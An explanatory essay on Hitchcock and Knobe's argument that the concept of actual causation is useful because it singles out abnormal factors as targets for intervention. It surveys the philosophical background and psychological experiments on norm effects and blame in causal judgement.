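# Hitchcock and Knobe on why a selective concept of cause is useful

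## What is actual causation, and why ask what it is for?

Actual causation is the relation people report when they say that one particular event caused another, for example that this spark caused this fire. Philosophers also call it token or singular causation, to distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock 2021) describes several features of judgements about actual causation. They concern particular events and don't settle whether sparks in general start fires. They depend on how things actually happened. People mostly make them once they know the outcome, and use them to decide who is to blame or who should pay for the damage.

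Most of the philosophical literature on actual causation tries to say what the relation consists in. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask what purpose the concept serves. Nobody could plan or predict much without causal knowledge, but people can know in detail what depends on what without ever naming one event as the cause of another, so it is hard to see why they need to name causes. Hitchcock and Knobe answer, roughly, that naming a cause points people to the factors they should change.

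### A poisoning in six equations

In Hitchcock and Knobe's opening example, Assassin and Backup set out to poison Victim. Assassin puts poison in Victim's drink, and Backup would have done so if Assassin had not. Either poison is lethal, and Victim drinks and dies. Philosophers call this a case of preemption, in which one factor produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it otherwise.

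Hitchcock and Knobe write the story as six structural equations. A structural equation gives the value of one factor in terms of the values of others. A factor has the value 1 if the event it represents happens and 0 if it does not. In the equations, "&" means "and", "∼" means "not", and "∨" means "or".

- AS = 1: Assassin sets off.
- BS = 1: Backup sets off.
- AP = AS: Assassin poisons the drink if, and only if, he has set off.
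- BP = BS & ∼AP: Backup poisons the drink if, and only if, he has set off and Assassin has not poisoned it.
- PD = AP ∨ BP: there is poison in the drink if, and only if, one of them has put it there.
- VD = PD: Victim dies if, and only if, there is poison in the drink.

Together the equations describe the story's causal structure, meaning the pattern of dependence among its factors. They are about this one evening, so the last one implies nothing about whether poisonings usually kill.

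These equations run in one direction, from right to left, unlike those of school algebra. Whether Assassin poisons the drink depends on whether he set off, and not the other way round. The direction matters when we ask what would happen if things were different. An intervention is a change made to a factor from outside. As McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, intervening in the equations means setting a factor to some value, regardless of what normally determines it, and leaving every other equation unchanged.

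To find out what would happen if Assassin did not poison the drink, we replace AP = AS with AP = 0. AS is still 1, because Assassin has set off but does not act. The fourth equation now gives BP = 1 & ∼0 = 1, so Backup poisons the drink. Then PD = 0 ∨ 1 = 1 and VD = 1, so Victim still dies. The same procedure works for any other change.

| | What happened | Assassin does not poison the drink | Backup never sets off | Both changes |
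|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin sets off (AS) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup sets off (BS) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assassin poisons the drink (AP) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup poisons the drink (BP) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison in the drink (PD) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Victim dies (VD) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An effect counterfactually depends on a factor if the effect would not have occurred without it. The common law uses this as its "but-for" test of causation, and by that test Assassin did not cause Victim's death, since Victim would have died without him. Hitchcock traces this problem back to at least 1925. Theories that tie causes to regularities in nature also get the case wrong. Given the laws of nature, Backup's presence, his willingness to act, the make-up of his poison and Victim's thirst are together enough for Victim to die, even though Backup did not cause the death.

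For practical purposes, though, the equations leave very little out, because they give a prediction for every combination of starting conditions. A bodyguard who had them would know that stopping only one poisoner wouldn't help, but stopping both or replacing the drink with a clean one would. A coroner could use them to answer any question about how the evening might have gone.

This is already much more than a record of correlations. *Three Concepts of Causation* (Hitchcock 2007) gives the example of a farming region where eelworms attack the oats. When there are more eelworms, farmers use more fumigant, and there are also more birds, because the birds eat the worms. Fumigant and birds therefore rise and fall together. Suppose each extra unit of eelworms brings *m* units of fumigant and *n* units of birds. Raising the fumigant from *f* to *f′* would not change the bird population, though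 someone who knew only the correlation might expect it to change by (*n*/*m*)(*f′* − *f*). When a farmer sets the fumigant level by hand, the structural equation for fumigant no longer applies, so the level is no longer linked to the number of birds. The later number of eelworms would change by *q*(*f′* − *f*), where *q* measures the fumigant's effect on them.

People also judge that Assassin caused the death and that Backup did not. Someone who has the six equations already knows whose poison went into the drink, what would have happened otherwise, and how to save the next victim in the same position. This judgment doesn't help them predict anything new, which raises the question of what it adds.

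We cannot simply read actual causation off a causal model. Such a model, Hitchcock points out, relates many factors at once and is not divided into separate statements of the form "C causes E". It is also objective, whereas everyday verdicts about causes partly reflect the values of the people who give them. In 2007 Hitchcock thought these verdicts were useful for assigning praise and blame, and *Cause and Norm* looks for a wider use.

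Hitchcock and Knobe describe a family of theories that replace abnormal features of a situation with more normal ones and then look for counterfactual dependence. Without Backup, the death depends on Assassin, as the last two columns of the table show, so these theories correctly count Assassin as a cause. But Backup was there, which makes it more puzzling why anyone should care which factor would have made a difference in a situation that did not occur.

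### Preemption and selection

People also add something to causal structure in cases with no backup. A fire that needed both a spark and oxygen has the equation "fire = spark & oxygen". If either factor is set to 0, there is no fire. The two factors play the same role in the equation, but people say that the spark caused the fire and regard the oxygen as background. Causal selection is this practice of singling out one or a few of the factors an outcome depended on as its cause or causes.

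The judgement about the fire differs from the judgement about Assassin, though both go beyond the equations and both end with somebody naming a single cause. In the fire, both factors pass the but-for test, and people name only one of them. People name Assassin in the poisoning even though neither man passes the test. A theory could explain one of these judgements without explaining the other.

The philosopher David Lewis, who put counterfactual dependence at the centre of the modern debate, deliberately separated the problem of preemption from the selection of one cause among several. In *Causation* (1973), he wanted an analysis that would distinguish genuine causes from preempted ones, such as Backup's readiness to act, but would count the oxygen as a cause of the fire just as much as the spark. *Cause and Norm* uses preemption to raise the question of what the concept of cause is for,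 but its answer and most of its evidence concern selection. It therefore has to show that the answer also covers preemption.

### Why Mill, Lewis and Hall set selection aside

Lewis used what philosophers now call an egalitarian concept of cause, which treats every factor the outcome depended on as equally a cause. *Causal selection and egalitarianism* gives the example of sending an email. Its causes include the author's click, the current running to the laptop, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion.

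The tradition goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843). In the chapter *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, Mill was looking for invariable sequences, where one thing always follows another. A single event is almost never invariably followed by another. If a man eats a certain dish and dies, people say that the dish killed him, but eating that dish is not always followed by death. Death always follows the meal combined with his constitution, his state of health that day and perhaps even the weather. "The real Cause," Mill concluded, "is the whole of these antecedents." Mill's view differs from Lewis's, since Lewis counts every one of these conditions as a cause and Mill thinks none of them deserves the name on its own. But they agree that nothing in the world marks out one condition above the rest.

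Mill also argued from the way people talk, citing the "capricious manner" in which they choose a cause from among the conditions. When a stone thrown into water sinks, they can equally well say that the cause was the earth, the stone's being close enough for the earth to attract it, or its being heavier than the water it displaces. Mill considered whether people name the condition that came last, as when they say a man fell from a ladder because his foot slipped and do not mention his weight, but he found that they do not keep to this or any other rule.

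But "capricious" seems too strong for some of Mill's own examples. People say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post. They also say that a chairman's casting vote caused all the effects of a law, and Mill explains that they do so to insist on the chairman's individual responsibility. A choice that varies with the speaker's purpose may still follow a pattern, and if it does, the purposes are worth studying.

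Lewis had a more modest reason for setting selection aside. He noted that people may pick out the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or just those they want to talk about. He declined to discuss "these principles of invidious discrimination" because he was after the "prior question" of what it is to be one of the causes at all. He was deciding what to study first, and he did not argue that selection is arbitrary. In a footnote, he named an existing account of selection, by Morton White, that would meet his needs.

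In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Ned Hall warns against judging a theory of causation by a narrower sense of "cause" that gives great weight to salience, that is, to what stands out. Suppose a theory counts the Big Bang among the causes of today's snowfall. A critic may object that nobody would cite the Big Bang if asked why it snowed, but Hall thinks this objection relies on the narrower sense. He found the same mistake in more serious examples. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets it alight. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, so a counterfactual theory makes the rain a cause of it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought this plainly unacceptable. Hall replied that it sounds so bad partly because the lightning is so much more salient, and that this has no bearing on an egalitarian theory.

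Collins, Hall and Paul offer what is probably the best case for the egalitarian view in *Counterfactuals and Causation*. If someone strikes a match in an ordinary room, it would be odd to say that the oxygen caused it to light. If the room had been without air until shortly before, mentioning the oxygen would be quite appropriate. They think it would be foolish to conclude that the oxygen is a cause only in the second room. On their view, the rooms differ in which fact stands out and is therefore worth reporting. Egalitarians still defend this argument. But their opponents can also use the example, because it shows that the shift is systematic. The oxygen stands out when its presence is unusual.

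Hitchcock and Knobe accept egalitarianism for causal structure, where spark and oxygen have equal status, but reject it for actual causation. They argue that if the concept of actual causation were egalitarian too, it would convey nothing beyond the causal structure, and people would do better to drop it and talk about patterns of dependence.

### Causes, conditions and norms

Some earlier writers had taken selection seriously, and the most important came from law. A fire may depend on oxygen and on an arsonist's parents having had him, but a court cannot hold the oxygen or the parents liable for it. In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré distinguished causes from "mere conditions". Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, reports their view that courts take this distinction from everyday thinking and that it is often a matter of fact rather than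 legal policy. Hart and Honoré relied on two principles, abnormality and choice. A careless smoker who drops a cigarette in a forest departs from the ordinary course of things, while the oxygen is part of that course. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, has since compared both principles with experimental psychology and concluded that they are well-founded.

We call something abnormal when it departs from a norm, and there are several kinds of norm. A statistical norm describes what usually happens, such as the typical temperature for the time of year. A prescriptive norm is a standard for what ought to happen, such as the rule against interrupting a speaker. Norms of proper functioning concern how a machine or an organ is meant to work. An event can fit one norm and violate another, as speeding does on a road where everyone speeds.

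Hitchcock and Knobe think that people combine judgements about what is usual with judgements about how people should behave. They observe that someone who describes a person as "abnormal" is usually making one overall judgement, which takes in both how rare such people are and how badly they behave. "Normality" means the overall degree of fit with both standards. Hart and Honoré had already proposed that normality affects which conditions people call causes, but they had not connected it with the psychology of how people imagine things going differently. Hitchcock and Knobe build on that connection.

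## How does the argument go?

Philosophers such as Nancy Cartwright and James Woodward had already argued that people need to know causal structure so they can predict what will happen when they change something, a view known as interventionism. A correlation is not enough for that, as in the case of the fumigant and the birds.

Interventionists define causation in technical terms that make no reference to agents. A definition that mentioned human goals would fail because there are causal relationships in astrophysics, where nobody could intervene even in principle. Interventionists bring in goals only to explain why anyone would want a concept defined this way, which is that it generally picks out factors people can change to get what they want. Hitchcock and Knobe take the same approach to actual causation. They describe how people judge it, and then ask separately why it is worth judging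 things that way.

### What could change and what should

Hitchcock and Knobe give the example of a student who got an F on a test and wonders how she might have avoided it. She would not have got the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All three claims may be true, but she is likely to think only about the drinking, and only that thought is useful to her before the next test.

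A full description of the causal structure would include the lion, the gravity and the drinking without ranking them, but Hitchcock and Knobe think that people do rank them when judging actual causation. Causal structure includes every factor that someone could change, alone or together with other factors, to get a different outcome, and the actual causes are the ones "that should be manipulated". In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar proposal, to treat whoever could have avoided a harm most cheaply as its cause. Hitchcock and Knobe acknowledge the resemblance, but their standard has nothing to do with economic cost.

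The student's case is a good illustration but weak evidence, because drinking less is both the most normal of her options and the only one within her power. She might ignore lions and gravity only because she can't control them. To show that normality matters in its own right, Hitchcock and Knobe need a case in which people could easily have changed either of two factors but still pick out only one.

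### The premises

Half of the argument describes how people make causal judgments, and the other half explains why judging that way is worthwhile. The argument can be set out in six steps and a conclusion.

How people judge:

1. To judge what caused an outcome, people imagine that some event had not happened, or had happened differently, and consider whether the outcome would have changed.
2. They imagine only the alternatives that seem relevant, and an alternative usually seems relevant when it replaces something abnormal with something more normal.
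3. So, among the factors an outcome depended on, people tend to judge that the abnormal ones caused it.

Why it is worthwhile:

4. People who want to change an outcome of some kind generally do better to make an abnormal factor more normal than to leave it in place and add another abnormality to counteract it.
5. Causal structure gives no reason to prefer one of these methods, since either would have changed the outcome.
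6. So judgements of actual causation tend to direct people towards good targets for intervention, and knowledge of causal structure alone would not.

Conclusion: the concept of actual causation serves a legitimate purpose.

Experiments can test the first three steps. Step 4 is a claim about which changes work best and do the least damage, and it could be true even if nobody picked out causes this way. Hitchcock and Knobe defend it with separate reasons for statistical norms, moral norms and norms of proper functioning.

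### What the argument leaves open

Hitchcock and Knobe want to explain why anyone should use the concept of cause that people have. They do not offer an analysis of actual causation. Even a perfect list of the conditions under which people call something a cause would leave their question open.

Hitchcock and Knobe also don't think that people look for targets for intervention when they judge causes. Someone who says that the spark caused the fire may have no plans to prevent fires, and people don't use "would this be a good thing to change?" as a criterion. A theorist studying these judgments from outside notices that they are useful.

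By the "purpose" of the concept of cause, Hitchcock and Knobe mean only that the concept is useful, however people came to have it. The word often suggests an origin, as when a biologist says that the heart is there to pump blood. In a footnote to *Cause and Norm*, they decline to say that people came to judge causes in this way because it was useful.

Finally, Hitchcock and Knobe accept that someone who applies the criteria perfectly will sometimes pick a poor target. They claim only that the criteria "generally tend to direct us toward" the better interventions. A single counterexample can't refute that claim, but the claim is also harder to establish because it depends on how often the criteria lead to better interventions. They support it with a handful of invented examples.

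### How an abnormal event comes to seem a cause

Suppose a journal sends a paper to a reviewer who believes that nobody should use the word "and" more than three times on a page, and he rejects it for that reason. The paper's writers would immediately think "if only it had gone to a more ordinary reviewer", and they might be unable to stop themselves. It would not occur to them to consider what would have happened if the reviewer had composed a catchy pop song about the manuscript, though they could work that out if somebody pressed them.

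These two thoughts differ in counterfactual relevance, which is how much an alternative to what happened seems worth considering. Relevance is separate from truth. Philosophers had mostly studied what makes a counterfactual statement true, while *Cause and Norm* is about which counterfactuals people think about.

An abnormal event brings a more normal alternative to mind. If a journal rejects a paper after a review by someone with bizarre standards, people imagine a reviewer with ordinary standards and realize that the journal might well have accepted the paper. They therefore judge that the choice of reviewer caused the rejection. The outcome may depend just as much on a normal event, but if people don't imagine that event not happening, they don't notice the dependence.

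Hitchcock and Knobe count both rare events and wrong actions as abnormal, and they suggest why people might put the two on a single scale. People often guess what others will do by assuming they will do what is best. They also assume that an option can't be very bad if many people choose it. Since what is common and what is right are each a rough guide to the other, one overall sense of what is normal may work well enough for judging both.

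### Evidence from "if only" thoughts

For statistical norms, Hitchcock and Knobe rely on a study by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*. Students read about Mr Jones, a banking executive who dies on his way home when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car at a junction. In one version, Mr Jones left work early to do some chores and drove his regular route. In the other, he left at the regular time but took the shore road to enjoy the view. Each version also included the fact that he sometimes made the other change to his routine. About sixty students read each version and completed the sentence "If only..." as his family and friends might have done. Kahneman and Tversky counted which details the students changed first.

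| What the student changed | Left early, regular route | Regular time, unusual route |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 8 | 33 |
| The time he left | 16 | 2 |
| What he did at the amber light | 19 | 14 |
| The other driver's presence | 18 | 13 |
| Something else | 1 | 3 |

In 49 of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, students replaced whatever had been unusual that day with what was normal. This fits the figure of "over 80%" that Kahneman and Miller later gave in *Norm Theory* (1986). Kahneman and Tversky compared changing an exception to the norm to skiing downhill on a cross-country course, which is easier than the uphill change from the norm to an exception. No student made a change that was neither uphill nor downhill, such as having Mr Jones reach the junction two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him and was the smallest change possible.

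The rest of the table fits the mechanism less well. The most abnormal thing in the story, by any standard, is a drugged teenager charging into a junction. Kahneman and Tversky called his behaviour the event that people naturally see as the cause, but only a minority of students removed him from the story. In the version where Mr Jones left early, slightly more students changed what he did at the amber light than removed the teenager. Mr Jones had braked hard when he could easily have driven through, but his family knew he often did this, so it was normal for him.

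Kahneman and Tversky explained why people neglected the driver with a second rule, that people tend to change something about whoever they are attending to. They tested it with a version that named the driver Tom and described how he had quarrelled with his father, grabbed the car keys and driven off. Of the students who answered on behalf of Tom's relatives, 68% removed Tom from the scene, mostly by imagining the keys out of reach, compared with only 28% of those who answered for the Jones family. Both groups had read the same story, so what people find worth imagining depends on point of view as well as on normality.

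Hitchcock and Knobe cite an unpublished study by D. Read as evidence for prescriptive norms. Participants read about two people playing cards, one of whom wins the hand, and completed the sentence "The outcome would have been different if...". They were much more inclined to imagine a stronger losing hand than a weaker winning hand. This is thin support, because it shows that people prefer to imagine things going better, but a player with a weak hand has not broken any rule, and nobody thinks that players ought to hold strong cards. Knobe later pointed to published experiments in which moral judgements affected the alternatives people considered.

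Another card game shows more clearly that people's preference for imagining what is normal can be overridden. In experiments that Dixon and Byrne report in *‘If only’ counterfactuals about exceptional actions*, a player called Peter usually bets 10 euros but this time bets 30. Three opponents would match a bet of 10 euros, two would match 20, and only one would match 30. When Peter lost, 50% of participants imagined him placing his usual bet and 20% imagined the equally unusual bet of 20 euros. When he won, the figures were 19% and 53%.

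The amounts of money explain the reversal. Peter won 30 euros in profit. His usual bet could have won him at most 30, 10 from each of three opponents, while the middle bet could have won him 40. People passed over the normal alternative when it offered no improvement. This is compatible with the mechanism in *Cause and Norm*, which also requires the outcome to differ in the imagined alternative. But it is evidence against the simpler view that the normal alternative comes to mind automatically and people only then check what would result. They seem to have some idea of the result they want before they choose what to imagine, which fits the claim that such thinking helps people to intervene.

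A single question can be enough to weaken the tendency to restore what is normal. Before telling some participants that Peter had lost, Dixon and Byrne asked them to explain what his best decision would be. In that group the preference for the usual bet almost disappeared, at 20% against 17%, and most people thought instead about luck, better cards or not playing at all.

### The professor and the pens

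None of these studies asked participants what caused the outcome, so Hitchcock and Knobe turn to an experiment that Knobe published with B. Fraser in 2008. In its story, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, and the receptionist keeps emailing the faculty reminders of the rule. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs a pen to write down an important message and finds none left.

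The equation has the same form as the one for the fire, "problem = professor takes a pen & assistant takes a pen". If either of them had left the pens alone, the receptionist could have written down her message. Both changes are easy to make, unlike the one in the example of the student's lion. Somebody could get the professor to obey the rule, or let him carry on and stop the assistant from taking a pen. Both would work, but Hitchcock and Knobe expect readers to feel that dealing with the professor would be more suitable.

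Participants rated one of two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8, well below the midpoint of 4, for "The administrative assistant caused the problem."

On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, the professor's action is abnormal because it breaks a rule. People therefore imagine that he had not taken a pen, see that there would have been no problem, and judge that he caused it. The assistant did something that the rules allow and that assistants usually do. There would have been no problem without her action either, but to see this, people would have to imagine her doing something less normal, and they tend not to.

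The pen story is better evidence than the student's F because it separates the rule from how common the behaviour is. Faculty members routinely take pens, so the professor did nothing unusual, and a theory on which only rarity mattered would have trouble explaining the ratings. Hitchcock and Knobe add that normality is partly comparative. If both groups took pens only rarely, the assistant's action would still be more normal than the professor's.

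Each participant saw only one statement, so those who rated the assistant didn't have to choose between her and the professor. They still disagreed that she had caused the problem. Hitchcock and Knobe infer that people treat possible causes as rivals, so a better candidate in the story makes the others seem less like causes.

This is direct evidence for step 3, that people select the abnormal factor, but only indirect evidence for the mechanism, because the experiment did not record what participants imagined. Participants might have chosen the professor because they blamed him. Hitchcock and Knobe try to rule out this explanation with stories about a drug and a machine in which nobody is to blame for the outcome.

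### Menzies's objection

The philosopher Peter Menzies (2010) used the pen case to criticise the mechanism in *Norms, causes, and alternative possibilities*. He was responding to a note in Knobe's *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, an article on how moral judgement affects many everyday concepts. Knobe had written that people judge whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have occurred without the first, and that moral judgements influence which possibilities they find relevant. Menzies took this to mean that moral judgements affect which counterfactuals people regard as true, and he objected that this cannot explain the ratings. There would have been no problem if the professor had not taken a pen, and none if the assistant had not taken one. Both counterfactuals are true, so their truth can't be what makes people treat the two actions differently.

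Menzies is right about the truth of the counterfactuals, as the equation shows, but Knobe's note was about their relevance. In *Cause and Norm*, too, people can accept both counterfactuals and still differ in how readily they think of them. Menzies later acknowledged this and wrote that Hitchcock and Knobe "provide the missing elements of the explanation".

The appeal to relevance therefore answers the objection, but it needs independent evidence. If the only evidence that people find the professor's alternative more relevant is that they call him the cause, then calling it relevant just redescribes their ratings. The "if only" studies measure relevance separately, but they used different stories. A better test would be to ask people both the causal question and the "if only" question about the same events.

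Menzies raised two further objections, directly against *Cause and Norm*. One was that it credits people with more mental capacities than they need, because it gives them both a general ability to understand counterfactuals and a tendency to find some counterfactuals more available than others. This seems the weaker of the two objections. Any event might have gone differently in endless ways, so people must have some means of ignoring most of them. Knobe gives the example of a dented car. People compare it with the same car undented, and never notice that it is standing on the ground rather than levitating. He thinks that the same selection of alternatives affects judgements about freedom, knowledge and intention. If so, Hitchcock and Knobe did not invent the tendency just to explain judgements about causes.

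The other objection is more serious. Menzies cited experiments by Mandel and Lehman, and later work by Mandel and by Byrne, in which people's judgements about causes differed from their counterfactual thoughts. People tended to name as causes whatever was sufficient for an outcome or produced it. When they thought about how it might have gone otherwise, they focused on the conditions that had enabled it or could have prevented it. The Jones study seems to show the same difference, since most students imagined alternatives that still included the driver, whom they would presumably have called the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe could reply that the students were speaking for a grieving family, and that the table includes only the first thing each student wrote. Even so, the study is awkward support for a theory on which people find causes by imagining alternatives.

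Menzies preferred to build normality into the idea of a cause. He followed Hart and Honoré, who had described a cause as something that interferes with the normal course of events and changes how they develop. In the normal course of events, the assistant takes a pen, the professor does not, and the receptionist has no problem. If the professor also takes a pen, the problem arises. The assistant's action is already part of the normal course, and removing it would still leave the receptionist with no problem. If we start from a normal version of the morning instead of the actual one, then, the problem depends on the professor's action but not on the assistant's.

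Knobe (2010), in *The person as moralist account and its alternatives*, called this hypothesis "completely correct" and cited *Cause and Norm* in its support. He objected that it describes a pattern in people's judgements without explaining why the concept of cause works that way, or why moral judgements affect so many other concepts similarly. Knobe and Menzies therefore agreed that people pick out the professor because he departed from a norm, but disagreed about the thinking behind this choice. The justificatory half of the argument depends only on what they agreed on. If Menzies was right about the psychology, steps 1 and 2 would need revision, but people would still select abnormal factors, and it would still be an open question whether those are the factors they should change.

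## Do norms shape causal judgements, or does blame?

People may have rated Professor Smith as the cause of the receptionist's problem because he broke a rule, as Hitchcock and Knobe think, or because they blamed him for it. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so the pen story can't show which is right.

If people call the professor the cause only because they blame him, then they do not find causes by imagining more normal alternatives, as steps 1 and 2 claim. Step 3 would also apply to fewer cases, because blaming wrongdoers gives nobody a reason to pick out a misplaced wire or a freak event. And if blame distorts what people say about causes, it would be strange to defend the concept of cause by pointing to the distorted judgements.

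### How blame could produce the pattern

Researchers call it a "norm effect" when people rate someone or something as more of a cause because it violates a norm. Blame could produce this effect in several ways. The simplest is that people who are asked who caused a problem mistakenly answer who is to blame for it.

*Cause and Norm* summarises a subtler explanation from the philosopher Julia Driver. People may know that the assistant helped to cause the problem but reject the statement that she did, to avoid accusing her. Anyone who asks about causes in this setting seems to be looking for someone to blame, so they think it would be misleading to agree.

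The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that blame distorts causal judgements. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, call this the bias view. People who see someone break a norm often want to blame him before they have worked out what he did or intended. To justify the blame, they exaggerate his part in the outcome. On this view, "cause" keeps a purely descriptive meaning, and the norm effect is a mistake in applying the word.

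Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and their colleagues see no mistake. On their responsibility view, "Mark caused the accident" ordinarily means something close to "Mark is responsible for the accident", so wrongdoing can be a good reason to call someone the cause. The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think the word "cause" has two readings. Depending on the conversation, people take "Did Mark cause the accident?" as a question about what brought the accident about or about whether to hold Mark accountable. Güver and Kneer call this the pragmatic view, because it attributes the norm effect to how people use language rather than how they think about causes.

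### The doctor's signature and the red wire

Hitchcock and Knobe noticed that the blame explanations they knew of all relied on a judgement that somebody is to blame for the outcome. Their own account needs only a judgement that a possible cause violated a norm. They therefore looked for stories in which something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for what follows. Their questionnaire had 3,422 participants, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. Each participant read eleven stories, and two of these bear on blame.

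In one vignette, an intern wants to give a patient a new drug for kidney problems. He needs the pharmacist's signature to confirm that the hospital has enough in stock, and the attending doctor's to confirm that the drug suits the patient. The pharmacist checks the stock and signs. The doctor knows that the drug can have very dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids using it for kidney problems, but he signs too. The patient recovers immediately, and the drug does no harm.

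The recovery depended on both signatures, just as the fire depended on both spark and oxygen. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of 3.9 to "The attending doctor's decision caused the patient's recovery" and 2.5 to the same statement about the pharmacist. Nobody can be to blame for a recovery, so people who confuse causing something with being to blame for it had no reason to rate the doctor higher. Nor did participants need to rate the pharmacist lower to avoid accusing the pharmacist of anything. Anyone who disapproved of the doctor and wanted to justify that feeling would be unlikely to do so by crediting him with the recovery.

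The result has two weaknesses. An average of 3.9 is just below the midpoint, so people did not on the whole agree that the doctor's decision caused the recovery; they only rejected the idea less firmly. The doctor and the pharmacist also had different jobs. The doctor judged whether the drug was right for the patient, while the pharmacist counted stock, so readers might think the doctor's decision mattered more even if he had followed the rules. *Cause and Norm* reports no version in which the hospital allowed the drug, so the policy may not account for the whole gap.

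The other story has no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, but not if only one of them does. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both touch it, and the machine short-circuits. Participants gave an average rating of 4.9 to the statement that the red wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit, and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire.

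The wire result is the stronger of the two. Both wires played the same part in the short circuit, yet their ratings fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, and nobody can blame a wire. A defender of the blame explanations would have to say that readers imagined a careless electrician or thought of the wire as if it were a person.

Hitchcock and Knobe add that the philosophers in their sample answered the same way as everyone else, which they think makes a simple confusion less likely. But they report the same two averages for philosophers in both stories, 5.3 and 3.5, with very different test statistics, so at least one pair is probably a misprint. Philosophers could also share a bias with everyone else.

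### Balls, paddles and outcomes that have not happened

Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, tested for the norm effect with videos of moving objects. In each video two balls collide, and one then heads toward a forked tube and a goal. A paddle near the tube can move and redirect the ball. Before watching, participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was supposed to do the opposite of what it then did. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what "will cause the ball to reach the goal" from a list that included the collision, the paddle and the shape of the tube.

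People were much more likely to choose a factor if it had broken the rule. In the first experiment, with 275 participants, breaking the rule multiplied the odds that people would choose a factor by 2.7 to 14, depending on the video. In the second, with 359, it multiplied them by 6 to 14. The effect was weaker in videos where the paddle moved after the collision. A third experiment suggested that this was because people also favour whatever happened most recently, a preference that sometimes counteracted the effect of the rule.

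Henne and colleagues chose an unfinished event because Alicke's model starts from people's reactions to something good or bad that has happened. In their case, the outcome had not happened yet, and a ball rolling into a goal does little harm. They accept that a supporter of Alicke could appeal to blame that people expect to feel later. But the supporter would have to explain how expected blame could apply to a paddle.

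People sometimes see intentions in moving shapes, so the fourth experiment, with 211 participants, varied how much the balls seemed like agents. Half saw plain balls and read that the laws of physics determined their movements. The other half saw balls with smiling faces and read that people were controlling them. This time the norm was statistical. Participants first watched five videos in which the balls never collided, or five in which they always collided and the paddle always moved to block the tube. In the test video, the balls collided and the paddle stayed still, so either the collision or the paddle's stillness was unusual, depending on which videos participants had watched.

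Participants thought a ball with a face was more likely to have hit the other ball on purpose. They still chose the unusual factor as the cause, and the faces made no significant difference. Henne and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the norm effect comes from how people consider alternatives rather than from blame.

This result counts against an explanation based on perceived intentions, but it is a weaker test of the view that responsibility drives causal judgements. The faces did not significantly raise participants' ratings of how responsible the ball would be, so that view would not have predicted an effect on causal judgements either. When the researchers added the responsibility ratings to their statistical model, the norm effect was no longer significant. They point out that this could be because people call things causes when they hold them responsible, or because people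 hold things responsible when they think of them as causes.

Henne and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips that compared people acting immorally with objects malfunctioning. Participants tended to name whatever had violated the norm as the cause, in much the same way for people and objects. The effect should have been weaker for objects if blame explained it.

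Much of this evidence comes from one kind of task, in which people learn about a single event and then judge what caused it. In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery (2013) complain that strong claims about norms rest on "one narrow type of data". They studied causes that people learn about from experience instead, and concluded that some kinds of causal thinking do not seem to respond to moral considerations at all. Hitchcock and Knobe can accept this, because they never thought that norms affected how people learn causal structure, and learning from repeated observation which factors make a difference is learning of that kind. But the finding does mean that nobody should generalize the norm effect to all causal thinking.

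### An office rule about telephones

In the pen story, the professor broke a rule meant to prevent the problem that arose. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, separated the rule from the outcome in a story about Alice and Zoe, who work for the same company and both use its central computer. Nobody knows that if two people are logged in at once, the computer immediately sends an empty email to an address that does not exist. One morning both log in, and the computer sends the email.

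The researchers wrote eighteen versions of this story. Alice and Zoe logged in together, or one of them logged in half an hour before the other. The outcome was neutral (as above), good (the computer deleted dangerous spam) or bad (it deleted emails containing important customer information). In half of the versions, Zoe broke a company rule that only Alice could log in during the morning, so that somebody was always free to answer the telephone. Of the 2,022 participants, 1,283 said who had caused the outcome, choosing from Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure". The other 739 rated how blameworthy or praiseworthy each woman's action was.

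When the two women logged in together, with no rule in place and a neutral outcome, 81.5% of participants said that both had caused it. When Zoe broke the rule about the telephone, 80.4% said that she alone had caused it, and 12% said that both had. The rule did not concern emails, and the email did no harm.

Timing also affected whom people named. With no rule and a neutral outcome, about 44% named whoever had logged in last and about 40% named both. But a broken rule mostly outweighed this preference for the later action. When Zoe broke the rule and logged in first, 62.7% still named her alone, and only 14.7% named Alice.

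Hitchcock and Knobe's account predicts the effect of the rule. Zoe's login was abnormal, and without it the computer would have sent no email. On their account, the rule's purpose doesn't matter as long as the outcome depended on the action that broke it. Since nobody could be to blame for a harmless email, the result also supports their case against explanations that rely on blame for the outcome.

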